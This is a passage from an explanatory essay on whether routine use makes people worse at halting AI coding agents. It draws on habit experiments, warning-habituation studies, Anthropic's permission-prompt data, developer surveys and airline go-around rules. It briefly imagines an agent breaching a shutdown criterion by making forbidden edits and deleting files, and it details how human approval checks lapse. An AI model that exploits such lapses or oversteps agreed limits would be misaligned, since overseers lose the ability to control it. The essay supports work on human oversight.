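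The Amsterdam participants also rated how automatic the pressing had felt. The three-day group's overall score was not reliably higher, but its members agreed more strongly that they had pressed without having to remember to. So an action can feel more automatic, in at least one respect, without becoming harder to stop. This is a reason for caution about studies of everyday habits that measure habit strength by asking people.

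De Wit and colleagues leave open the possibility that practice creates habits. Participants in all five experiments made some responses for devalued results, and the training may have been too short. The researchers also suspect that healthy people have enough deliberate control to override any habits they form. The original snack study took place inside a brain scanner, where the noise and probable stress may have weakened people's control.

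Another classic test has been no better at detecting habits. It stops the reward from depending on the response and checks whether people keep responding. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports no sign of habit after three days of training, and attributes this to the test being insensitive.

### Did the reward really lose its value?

Two other teams later repeated the snack study and again found that extra training made no difference. But they noticed that most participants hardly changed their pressing after eating their fill, even after a single day of training. They concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that further practice has no added effect.

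In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) propose a more mundane explanation, that many participants still wanted the snack. They did not have to eat it during the test, so they could have been earning food for later, or pressing because they had nothing else to do. De Houwer raised a similar objection to the stale popcorn experiment.

To check, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced snacks with money. They had 107 students in Málaga press keys to collect diamonds and gold bars, both of which added to their pay. The researchers then announced that one of the two would now reduce their pay. Once again, three days of training produced no more persistence than one day. A statistical sorting put 71 of the 107 students in the group that clearly cut back on collecting that item. That group included 40 of the 52 people with three days of training (77%)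 but only 31 of the 55 with one day (56%). If persistence came from habit, a smaller share of the students with three days of training should have cut back. The researchers suggest that the students with more training understood the game better.

The students who cut back least also gave the money-losing reward higher ratings before the test began. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data from the two earlier snack studies and likewise found that people whose liking for the snack had dropped less changed their behaviour less.

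These correlations are modest (0.32 in the new data, 0.20 and 0.28 in the old), so failed devaluation may be only part of the explanation, although a single rating of pleasantness is a noisy measure and noise weakens correlations. The researchers also changed both the reward and the method of devaluing it, without a comparison group that followed the original procedure. The study makes it hard to maintain that strong habits form within a day, but I would not read it as evidence that people form no habits in such tasks. Nor do the researchers, who point out that participants could press at their own pace and so had time to overrule a habit.

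### A race between two responses

If people overrule their habits when they have time, a test should give them less time. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) did this in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*. They used a remapping test, which changes the correct response to a cue and counts how often people return to the old one. The 22 participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols and practised for 4,000 trials over four days. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols.

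When participants worked at their own pace, they learned the new arrangement in about 40 trials, no more than they needed for a set of symbols they had hardly practised. By that measure, four days of practice had created no habit. The researchers then controlled the timing by playing four evenly spaced tones. Participants had to press on the fourth, and the symbol appeared 0 to 1.2 seconds before it.

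People guessed when they had less than about 0.3 seconds to prepare. With roughly 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, they pressed the old key more often than chance, and with more time they mostly pressed the right one. They did not press the old key more often than chance for symbols they had barely practised. In the first 0.3 seconds after people could respond accurately, they pressed the old key 25 percentage points more often after four days of practice than after minimal practice. A small difference remained even with 0.9 to 1.2 seconds to prepare.

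Hardwick's team explains this as a race. The symbol leads people to prepare the practised response automatically, and a slower, deliberate process then replaces it with the correct one. Preparing a response does not trigger it, so the habit shows only if the person acts in the interval between the two. In the simplest form of the model:

P(old response at time t) = P(A < t) × P(B > t)

Suppose that the practised response is ready after an average of 350 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 50, and the correct response after an average of 500, with a standard deviation of 100. For someone who acts at 400 milliseconds, there is an 84% chance that the practised response is ready and an 84% chance that the correct one is not, so they make the practised response 71% of the time. Someone who acts at 700 milliseconds makes it about 2% of the time. I made up these numbers for illustration,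 but they reproduce the rise and fall that the team observed.

In this model, practice can strengthen a habit by making the old response ready sooner. If more practice brings A forward to 300 milliseconds and leaves B unchanged, the chance of the old response at 400 milliseconds rises from 71% to 82%. Similarly, 14 people who practised for 20 days made more old responses under time pressure than the four-day group, apparently because the old response was ready sooner. The team could explain its data without supposing that habits vary in strength, though it could not rule that out. The results therefore don't require the earlier formula's assumption that H builds up gradually, but they don't refute it either.

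People in the 20-day group also slipped more when they could take their time. They needed 76 trials to learn the new arrangement, nearly twice as many as the others, and their slips were fast. The team attributes this to a habit of answering quickly, which persisted when it no longer suited the task. Long practice can therefore make people hurry even when the task doesn't require it. This may have happened to the Singapore physicians, whose dismissals sped up.

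Oh and Collins (2025), in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, gave people more to think about instead of forcing the timing of their responses. Each trial had three steps. Participants were told which of two rules applied only at the first step and had to remember it until the third, when they had three seconds to respond and could change their answer. People who had practised one rule for 600 trials slipped towards it more than people who had practised for 200, mainly in responses made about 0.5 to 1.5 seconds after the cue. The difference had largely disappeared by two to three seconds.

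Slips can appear well after half a second when people are holding a plan in mind, which is closer to office work than waiting for a tone is. Participants in both groups corrected many of their early errors, but an overseer who mistakenly approves the deletion of a folder may have no chance to correct it.

### Switching and withholding under the same clock

In Hardwick's task, unlike in outcome devaluation tests, people had little time and had to make a different response instead of none. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, tried to separate the effects of these two differences by using the same training and deadlines for both tests.

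Participants played a game in which a character called Sam contacted four organisations, shown as coloured buildings, by phone or by bicycle. The right choice produced a picture of people or of a landscape and earned 20 points, but participants lost 5 points for every response. Training took six sessions of 240 trials, and participants chose correctly more than 96% of the time. In the test, they had to respond on the third of three tones, and the building appeared between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds before that tone.

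In the remapping experiment, 28 people were told that two organisations now preferred the other way of being contacted. They practised the new rule without time pressure until they got more than 80% right. In the devaluation experiment, 29 people learned that Sam was bored with either people or nature, and that they should not respond to the two buildings that led to that category.

In the remapping test, when participants had 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, they responded correctly on about 64% of trials with changed cues and 89% with unchanged ones. This gap narrowed from 25 percentage points to about 8 at the longest preparation times.

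With only two options, any wrong response to a changed cue was also the old response, so some of the errors must have been guesses. But guessing would also lower accuracy on unchanged cues, so it can't easily explain the gap between the two. A more serious problem is that people had practised the new rule only briefly, and a recently learned rule may be slow to come to mind even without a competing habit. Hardwick's team could check for this using symbols people had barely practised, but Rafei and colleagues had no such comparison, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

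People who had to withhold a response did much better. Even at the shortest preparation times, they withheld it on about 83% of trials with devalued cues, and extra time did not significantly change that rate. Rafei and colleagues had predicted that slips would become rarer as people had longer to prepare, but the trained response to devalued cues became slightly more common.

| Preparation time, compared with 0.2–0.5 seconds | Old responses in remapping | Slips in devaluation, all 29 people | Slips in devaluation, without two people |
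|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.8 seconds | down 19 points | up 4 points (not significant) | up 1 point (not significant) |
| 0.8–1.1 seconds | down 27 points | up 7 points | up 3 points |
| 1.1–1.4 seconds | down 28 points | up 6 points | up 2 points (not significant) |

Two participants had been doing the opposite of what the instructions asked. Without them, the rise was at most about half as large and remained statistically significant only between 0.8 and 1.1 seconds, so it is too weak to base a theory on.

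Much of the puzzle comes from counting slips without asking how often people responded at all. At the shortest times, participants also failed to respond to 21.5% of the cues that still called for a response. When rushed, they tended to do nothing, and for half of the cues in this test doing nothing was correct. So the 83% partly reflects hesitation, though the large difference between 83% and 21.5% shows that people were telling the cues apart. Rafei and colleagues corrected for the hesitation with an index that compares responding to devalued and still-valued cues:

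Habit index = 1 − (share of valued cues responded to − share of devalued cues responded to)

The index is 0 for someone who responds to every valued cue and no devalued ones, and 1 for someone who responds equally often to both. It started at about 0.38 and fell by at most 0.06 with more time. In remapping, a similar index started at about 0.50 and fell by as much as 0.41. On this measure, habit-like responding fell with more time in both tests, but much more in remapping.

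Even the slips in devaluation may not have been habits. Participants correctly matched 93% of buildings to pictures in the first session, but only 79% before the test. Those who knew less tended to distinguish less between valued and devalued cues. Rafei and colleagues refreshed this knowledge before the test, but did not check whether participants had accepted that one of the pictures was now worthless. The researchers therefore interpret many of the slips as deliberate responses based on a mistaken belief about the outcome.

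The two experiments were small and recruited their participants separately, so the comparison between them was not randomised. Its result agrees with work by Du and Haith, described by Rafei and colleagues, in which one day of training produced much stronger evidence of habit when people had to switch responses than when they had to withhold them. Du and Haith also found that extensive practice made withholding harder, but only for associations people had learned outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2. The 83% is therefore limited reassurance about an overseer who has used a tool daily for a year, which is much longer than six days of practice.

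### Denying, not opening, suspending

These experiments tested for habit in people who knew exactly which responses had become wrong. None of them measured scrutiny, continued use of a tool or halting. Applying the results to the team lead and the coding agent is therefore an inference, and it is stronger for some acts of halting than for others.

Clicking "deny" where the lead usually clicks "approve" resembles remapping. The results suggest that a lead who answers almost as soon as the prompt appears runs a real risk of approving by mistake.

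The lead's task is harder than the laboratory one in two respects. Participants could tell which rule applied from each building's colour, whereas the lead has to read a prompt to see that it is for a forbidden edit. Participants also expected exceptions, because half of the cues in the test had changed, but the lead may go for weeks without one. On the other hand, if the agent waits for an answer, the lead has a third option, which is not to click anything yet. This stops the action for the time being, and the lead only has to withhold a response.

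Not opening the agent on Friday morning also resembles withholding a response, which people did well even when rushed. But outcome devaluation leaves out what makes this hard for the lead. It removes the value of the result, whereas the agent's code is just as useful on Friday as it was on Wednesday, despite the breached shutdown criterion. A lead who opens the agent anyway may be like the snack-study participants who kept pressing because they still wanted the snack.

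Neither test resembles interrupting or suspending a running agent, because both count unwanted responses and failing to suspend an agent is an omission. When rushed, Rafei and colleagues' participants tended to do nothing, which helped them avoid mistakes. The same tendency would leave an agent running.

### Hurried and unhurried decisions

Some of the Singapore physicians' dismissals took less than a second, which is fast enough for practised responses to intrude in laboratory tests. On average, though, even the practised physicians took more than two seconds, and by then the effect in Oh and Collins's experiment had mostly faded.

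But those seconds may matter less than they seem to, because in the race model the outcome depends on whether a person acts before the correct response is ready. Recognising a coloured building takes a fraction of a second, but working out whether a command touches another team's files might take ten seconds. A lead who approves after three seconds would then be as hurried, in the model's terms, as a participant who responds after 400 milliseconds. This comparison goes well beyond what anyone has tested. Such a lead would also be approving before they had finished reading, a failure of scrutiny that complacency could produce without any habit.

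Hardwick's team suggests that hidden habits are most likely to surface when people have little time to respond, as when a driver has to avoid a hazard, and so could matter most when the stakes are high. An overseer who sees an agent deleting files might likewise reach for the control they use every day instead of the one that stops the agent.

Under the race model, habit can explain very little about decisions that take minutes or days. If the lead spends Thursday afternoon wondering whether to suspend the agent and has still not done so by evening, the correct response was available for hours. A practised response that is ready a few hundred milliseconds early can't account for that delay, so something else must, such as reluctance, doubt about the rule, or other work.

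A slow decision can still depend on a quick act, as when the lead opens the agent on Friday despite Thursday's decision. Whether the lead does so probably depends less on speed than on remembering the decision at that moment. The laboratory tests hardly examine this, because participants had heard the new rule shortly before the test. Participants in the study by Hardwick's team also had to respond to a symbol, and the team says it is unclear how such habits relate to those that lead people to start an activity unprompted.

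## Do people check AI actions less carefully as approvals pile up?

An overseer who approves a request without reading it can't notice that it breaches a shutdown criterion. The laboratory tests suggest that practice could make such approvals more common, but they used coloured buildings and unfamiliar symbols. Several 2026 studies looked instead at people who approve AI agents' actions. Most found that people with more practice checked less, although experienced users of one coding agent also interrupted it more often.

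### Security warnings and partly automated cars

Computer security researchers studied this problem long before AI agents. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) reported in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further repetitions. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) found in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* that this pattern, which is habituation rather than habit, held across a five-day working week.

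Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), also tracked where 15 people looked as they viewed warnings on five consecutive days. Participants' eyes came to rest about 9.1 times per warning on the first day but only 7.4 times on the fifth. Their attention only partly recovered overnight. These figures measure scrutiny, and participants did not have to obey the warnings they saw in the scanner.

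The same team then ran a field experiment in which people did have to. Each weekday for three weeks, students downloaded and ranked three apps from an online store the researchers had secretly built. The researchers told them not to install any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and students had to pass a quiz on this rule before starting. The researchers also warned them that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many such apps.

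The 102 students who took part for at least seven days refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% at the end. Among those who saw a warning of the same design every time, the rate fell to 55%. Among those whose warning kept changing its appearance, it fell only to 76%. For the unchanging warning, the researchers' statistical model comes to roughly this, leaving out a term for overnight recovery:

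log-odds of refusing = 2.08 − 0.027 × (warnings already seen)

A student who has seen no warnings has an 89% chance of refusing. The students saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day, or about 71 over the three weeks, and after that many the chance falls to 54%. Each warning lowers the chance only slightly, so a student would probably not have noticed the change from one day to the next.

This experiment resembles the team lead's situation more closely than most, because it measured whether people denied a single action under a rule they knew. The students still seemed to care about the risks at the end, when they rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average. But they had installed risky apps without coming to any harm, and refusing an app meant finding another one to rank, so part of the decline may have been deliberate.

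The comparison between the two kinds of warning is more informative because the researchers assigned them at random and varied only their appearance. Some of the decline must therefore come from seeing the same design repeatedly. The experiment can't show whether this happens through habituation or habit, because a new design both attracts attention and removes a familiar cue for tapping "accept".

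Drivers of partly automated cars also become less attentive with practice. In 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, reported a month-long field trial of a system that steered and kept its distance from the car ahead. Drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. The trial was small, and it measured how closely drivers paid attention. Complacency seems a better explanation than habit, because the drivers were neglecting to watch the road rather than repeating a response to a cue.

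### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, a coding agent much like the one in the running example. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

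Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was about to replace most approval prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

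The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with people checking less carefully after repeated approvals, but it explains only a small part of the testers' poor performance. If all of them had done as well as those who saw the command early, about 179 would have blocked it instead of 143. Even near the start, before they had had much practice in the session, five out of six approved it.

The participants may have arrived with a habit of approving, since Anthropic describes them as professional testers. They may also have had little reason to worry, because the code was not theirs and the environment existed only for the study. Approving a destructive command where there was nothing to destroy was not necessarily careless. Developers working on their own projects might do better, though we can't tell from the experiment by how much.

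The decline within sessions is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the vendor never compared the same person's responses early and late in a session. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the timing at random or how many testers were in each group. If the timing depended on how quickly people worked, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts might have been people who always clicked fast.

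Older experiments on dialog boxes make the result more believable. In one that Vance and colleagues summarise, only 14% of people immediately noticed that the content of a repeated message had changed. In another, showing the message more often cut the share who noticed immediately to about a third. The decline among Anthropic's testers was similar in size.

Anthropic published the experiment to justify a change to its product, and a low score for human reviewers helped its case. The comparison with the automated check is also incomplete because it covers only dangerous commands. A check that refused everything would have scored 100%, so we also need to know how often the check and the testers refused harmless commands.

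The outcome was whether testers denied a single action, which is the narrowest kind of halting. The testers had not agreed to a shutdown criterion, and nobody measured their habit strength. Anthropic also doesn't report how long they took to answer, which would have been useful because a tester who approved within half a second probably hadn't read the command, while one who took ten seconds may have read it and misjudged it.

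Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people who saw fewer prompts blocked less in a shorter task, the reverse of what might be expected if a growing number of prompts were the main problem. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated day of 18 actions by an AI agent, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied each action. Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and saw an average of 10.9 prompts.

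The group with fewer prompts blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The rates inferred from Yan's counts are roughly 40% for this group and 60% for the group that saw every action. Participants had usually told the system to ask them, and a person approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, so the rules themselves were mostly not the cause.

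Eighteen prompts may be too few to make people less careful, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's result. Yan's participants also had reason to object to more than a third of the actions, while each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The lead may go weeks without seeing a forbidden edit, which is closer to the testers' situation.

### Approving 97% of prompts

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, and takes this as a sign that many users click reflexively. The approval rate alone isn't enough to establish that, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if 3% of prompts deserved a refusal. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

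The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. Users can dislike a plan for many reasons other than danger, and rejecting it is an easy way to ask for a better one, so we should expect them to reject plans more often than permission prompts. Still, the difference makes it unlikely that users approve prompts because they defer to the agent about everything. Something about permission prompts in particular seems to lead users to approve them, perhaps that they are frequent and look alike, or that users reasonably think a plan deserves more of their time.

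Some of the approvals were clearly mistakes. Anthropic used an AI model to grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions manually, and in 2.4% of those that used the automated check. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and people chose which mode to use, so the difference may partly reflect who chose each mode and for what work.

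Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a third (33.6%) of those respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. A fifth said they approved requests by default, while nearly half said they read them carefully. One interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely.

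In the same survey, 76.6% also said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. Someone who does this reliably could skim hundreds of harmless prompts and still catch the dangerous one. Anthropic's testers mostly missed the dangerous command, even though it was supposed to be obvious. An overseer has to read at least part of a prompt to know that it deserves a closer look.

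Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes may still often approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved agent actions without close review. The survey covered seven types of action, including reading sensitive files and running destructive commands, and 64% of developers often approved at least one type this way. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

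In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents probably didn't make people careless. A more likely explanation is some other difference between the groups, such as how deeply they involve agents in their work. These surveys recorded what people said about their own scrutiny at one time, so they can't show that experience changed it.

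Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for the commands that agents run on a computer, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off. Starting a session without prompts is usually a decision, even if a tiresome run of prompts led to it, whereas someone may click "don't ask again" without thinking. Turning off the prompts also removes what would trigger a habit of approving, along with the chance to deny individual actions.

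### Code reviewers over seven months

People have much more time to think when reviewing finished code than when answering a prompt. When an agent finishes work on a shared software project, it submits the changes as a pull request. A person then approves them, asks for changes, or comments without a verdict. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. These reviewers submitted 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025.

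The researchers sorted the reviews into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer had at the time. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the group with the least experience to 42.4% in the group with the most, with some ups and downs in between, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. People who did many reviews count for more in these pooled figures. When Yu and colleagues compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the average approval rate rose less, from 30.5% to 36.6%. Just over half of the reviewers approved more often in the later half, and 28% approved less often.

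Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on particular lines of code, down from 1.01 per review to 0.79, and those whose approval rates rose more tended to have larger drops in comments. Yu and colleagues consider this the best evidence for what they call reflexive habituation. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more often but inspected the code as thoroughly as before.

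The comments are weak evidence for that argument. Reviewers comment when they choose to raise a problem or question, so someone who reads good code closely may have nothing to write. Better code from the agents would raise approvals and reduce comments even if people still read every line. All four of the main agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality, which they acknowledge is a crucial gap. They also use "habituation" to mean less inspection after good experiences, which is closer to automation complacency than to habit, and they did not test whether a cue prompted the approvals.

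In January 2025, reviewers in the same projects approved agents' code less often than people's code (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, they approved agents' code about 10 percentage points more often. So reviewers had not just become more lenient with everyone, and tiredness that affected all their reviews would not explain the change. Better agents would explain it, and so would growing trust in them.

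Yu and colleagues tried to separate changes in the reviewers from changes in the code by testing whether a person's experience or the calendar date better predicted approval. Experience was the better predictor, but the two are hard to separate because a person gains experience as time passes. The rise in approval was clear only for GitHub Copilot, at 9.1 points. For Devin it was 3.8 points, with a margin of error that includes no change, and the results for the other two agents were too uncertain to show a trend.

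The median wait between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes the time the request sat in a queue, so it doesn't show whether reviewers spent longer checking. A reviewer could leave a request until the next morning and then approve it in twenty seconds. Longer checks would be evidence against habit, because practised responses usually get faster, as the alert dismissals in Singapore did.

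*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether reviewers' comments became vaguer with experience, as they might if reviewers were less attentive. Across 10,104 comments from the same group of reviewers, it found no significant decline in how varied the vocabulary was, how much information the words carried, how often comments pointed to specific code, or how often they suggested an action or asked a question. The average comment was about 17.5 words long in both the first and last deciles.

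Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the ones they wrote were as specific as before, which makes a general loss of care less likely. It doesn't rule out reflexive approval, because someone who approves without reading usually leaves no comment to analyse. Changes in the approval rate tended to come before changes in how technical the comments were. The researchers had expected wording to deteriorate before approvals rose, which would have made it an early warning.

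Yu and colleagues found that each reviewer's comments drifted in style by more than chance would predict, though in different directions for different people. They suggest using this drift to monitor reviewers, but it doesn't seem ready for that. A program that used it to identify comments from the later half of a reviewer's history scored 0.74 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, while always guessing "later" would score 0.71. Reviewers who moved to a different part of a project would also write about different things, even if they were just as attentive.

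### More auto-approval and more interruptions

People who check less in advance may still stop an agent while it is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined both behaviors using Claude Code usage records. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

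Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action before it happens, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. This is important evidence against the idea that routine use makes people less willing to halt AI tools. Anthropic counted actual interruptions of running tasks, in ordinary work and on a large scale, and more experienced users interrupted more often.

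Some of the rise in interruptions may simply replace refusals, though, because people who approve every action can stop the agent by saying no at a prompt, while those who have turned the prompts off have to interrupt it. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input whatever the user's habits. The product asks for approval by default, so some of the shift towards auto-approval may just be people changing a setting they never liked.

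The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The comparison included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been quicker to interrupt it from the start. Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because they were less vigilant or because less was going wrong.

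When Anthropic had its own AI model classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The common reasons listed did not include the agent breaking a rule. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

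Users therefore seem to interrupt an agent mostly to steer it, pausing it briefly to get better work and then carrying on. This gives them practice in finding the stop control, which should make them quicker to interrupt an agent that is visibly going wrong. It is less relevant to suspending an agent that is doing good work but has broken an agreed limit. None of these studies tested whether anyone suspends a tool because it has met a shutdown criterion.

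If the lead has followed the pattern of experienced users, the agent may well be running without prompts by Thursday. The lead then can't approve the forbidden edit out of habit, but the agent also doesn't have to wait for an answer before making it. To recognize a second breach, the lead would have to spot the edit in the agent's output or in a record of its actions, and remember Tuesday's. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited what their agents did, so many of them would struggle to confirm that a second breach had happened.

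## Do people stop when a rule tells them to, or work without a tool they rely on?

Airline crews work under a rule much like a shutdown criterion, but flight data show that they usually don't follow it. Many workers with the authority to stop an unsafe job say they wouldn't use it, and some software developers avoid doing tasks without AI, even for pay. In most of these cases, people seem to have decided not to stop, and habit doesn't explain that decision well.

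### The rule for unstable approaches

An approach to a runway is stable when the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed and rate of descent, with its flaps and wheels set for landing and its checklists finished. Airlines set a height by which the approach must be stable, often 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. If it isn't stable by then, or becomes unstable later, the crew must go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) allows an exception when a specific hazard would make going around more dangerous than landing. A tight schedule or unease about the manoeuvre doesn't count as a hazard.

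The rule resembles the team lead's. People agree on the condition in advance and have to interrupt something already under way when it is met, so compliance measures halting.

The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, has sponsored research on this rule since 2011. Its final report, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), estimates that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue to a landing in 95% to 97% of those. At these rates, crews would abandon only 10 to 20 of the 350 to 400 unstable approaches in every 10,000. *Go-Around Noncompliance During Unstabilized Approaches and Landings in Commercial Aviation* (Ross and Tomko, 2021) also found that crews in US incident reports usually landed.

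Even these figures may overstate how often crews follow the rules. Airlines that track compliance told the project that their software reports an approach only if it breaks more than one limit, but most airlines' rules require a go-around after a single breach. Crews probably continue the approach at least as often when the breach is minor.

It is less clear whether compliance is changing. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) still gives a rate of 3% to 5%, but that figure comes from historical data. In the same month, the UK regulator reported a rise in the number of unstable approaches that crews continued. It gave no rate, so the rise may mean that crews ignored the rule more often or that more approaches were unstable.

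A couple of airlines told the project off the record that their compliance was close to 100%, so outsiders can't check the figure. If it is right, it seriously weakens any explanation based on practice alone, because those airlines' pilots have presumably landed as many times as other pilots.

### Why landing safely can mislead

The UK regulator estimates that continuing an unstable approach makes an adverse event, such as a hard landing or tail strike, 80 to 100 times more likely. But most of these approaches end without incident, and the regulator warns that crews and airlines can mistake this for evidence that the risk was acceptable.

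Suppose something goes wrong after one in 10,000 stable approaches. At 90 times the risk, it would go wrong after about one in 111 unstable ones. A pilot who flies 200 approaches a year, 4% of them unstable, would have eight unstable approaches a year. If the pilot continued all of them, something would go wrong about once every 14 years on average. The baseline risk and the number of flights are invented, but the example shows how a pilot could conclude from long experience that the rule is too cautious. The team lead might draw the same conclusion if Tuesday's edit to another team's file did no harm.

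The rule may be too cautious in places. Blajev and Curtis report that, by pilots' accounts, one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. They accept that crews should go around only when landing is the greater risk. They proposed revising the criteria because some may trigger go-arounds from approaches that carry very little risk. Some crews who don't comply may therefore be responding reasonably to a poorly drawn rule.

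### What pilots remember about carrying on

Smith, Jamieson and Curtis (2013), in *Why Do We Forgo the Go-Around?*, surveyed 2,340 pilots about the most recent unstable approach they could recall. Just over half had both continued and abandoned such approaches in the past five years, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them one kind to describe. The table gives these pilots' average answers on six-point scales, as Blajev and Curtis report them.

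| | Pilots describing a go-around | Pilots describing a continued approach |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the instability as risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Felt confident about performing a go-around | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| Felt tired | 2.75 | 2.92 |
| Agreed with the company's policy | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Expected the company to support a go-around | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Thought afterwards that they should have decided otherwise | 1.43 | 4.15 |

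Before the decision, pilots who landed and pilots who went around differed by far the most in how dangerous the approach seemed to them. Those who landed felt just as able to go around and were no more tired. Smith and colleagues also stress that pilots who landed expected less support from their companies, but in the randomised group that difference is tiny and not statistically significant.

Among the pilots in this group who described continuing, 46% said that they had discussed a go-around first. They had the rule in mind and landed anyway, so habit can't explain their decision. The others are harder to classify, because a crew that never discusses a go-around may be acting out of habit or may see nothing to worry about. Pilots who described continuing were also more likely to report clear weather than those who didn't continue (85% against 73%). A clear view of the runway might prompt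 pilots to land out of habit, but good weather also makes an untidy approach easier to correct.

Flying experience also doesn't settle whether habit kept pilots on course for the runway. In the two randomised groups, pilots who continued had flown about 9,500 hours and those who went around about 10,100. Habit might lead more practised pilots to continue more often, but nearly all of these pilots had practised so much that any habit of landing would have levelled off years earlier, so a difference of a few hundred hours would reveal little.

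When the researchers asked directly what had influenced the decision, pilots who landed gave the highest ratings to their experience and to the crew's competence, coordination and communication. In other words, they trusted themselves to fix the problem. Smith, Jameson and Curtis (2013), in *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around*, add that these pilots admitted feeling moderate peer pressure and some reluctance to take on the demands of a go-around. They rated pressure from the company very low.

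A second experiment suggests that many pilots don't accept the rule's limits. The researchers asked 1,754 of the pilots to imagine a flight and say how far out of limits the aircraft would have to be before they personally would go around. At 1,000 feet, more than 80% saw no need to go around if the aircraft was 10 knots above the reference landing speed, and at 50 feet, nearly 20% still saw no need. They were stricter about the flight path, and by 500 feet only about 10% would tolerate straying from it by more than the published limit.

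Many pilots, then, intended to go around if the approach looked dangerous to them, and most of the time it didn't. They had never firmly intended to obey the rule, so habit had no such intention to override. The lead does the same thing when deciding that one settings file hardly counts.

Pilots in the survey were describing events from about three years earlier on average, and they knew how each one had turned out, so those who landed without trouble may remember less danger than they felt. Smith and colleagues saw little sign of this, because pilots' stated reasons matched their detailed recollections, but both came from the same people in the same survey. Random assignment determined only which event a pilot described, so the events themselves could still differ, and the approaches that pilots abandoned may well have been more dangerous.

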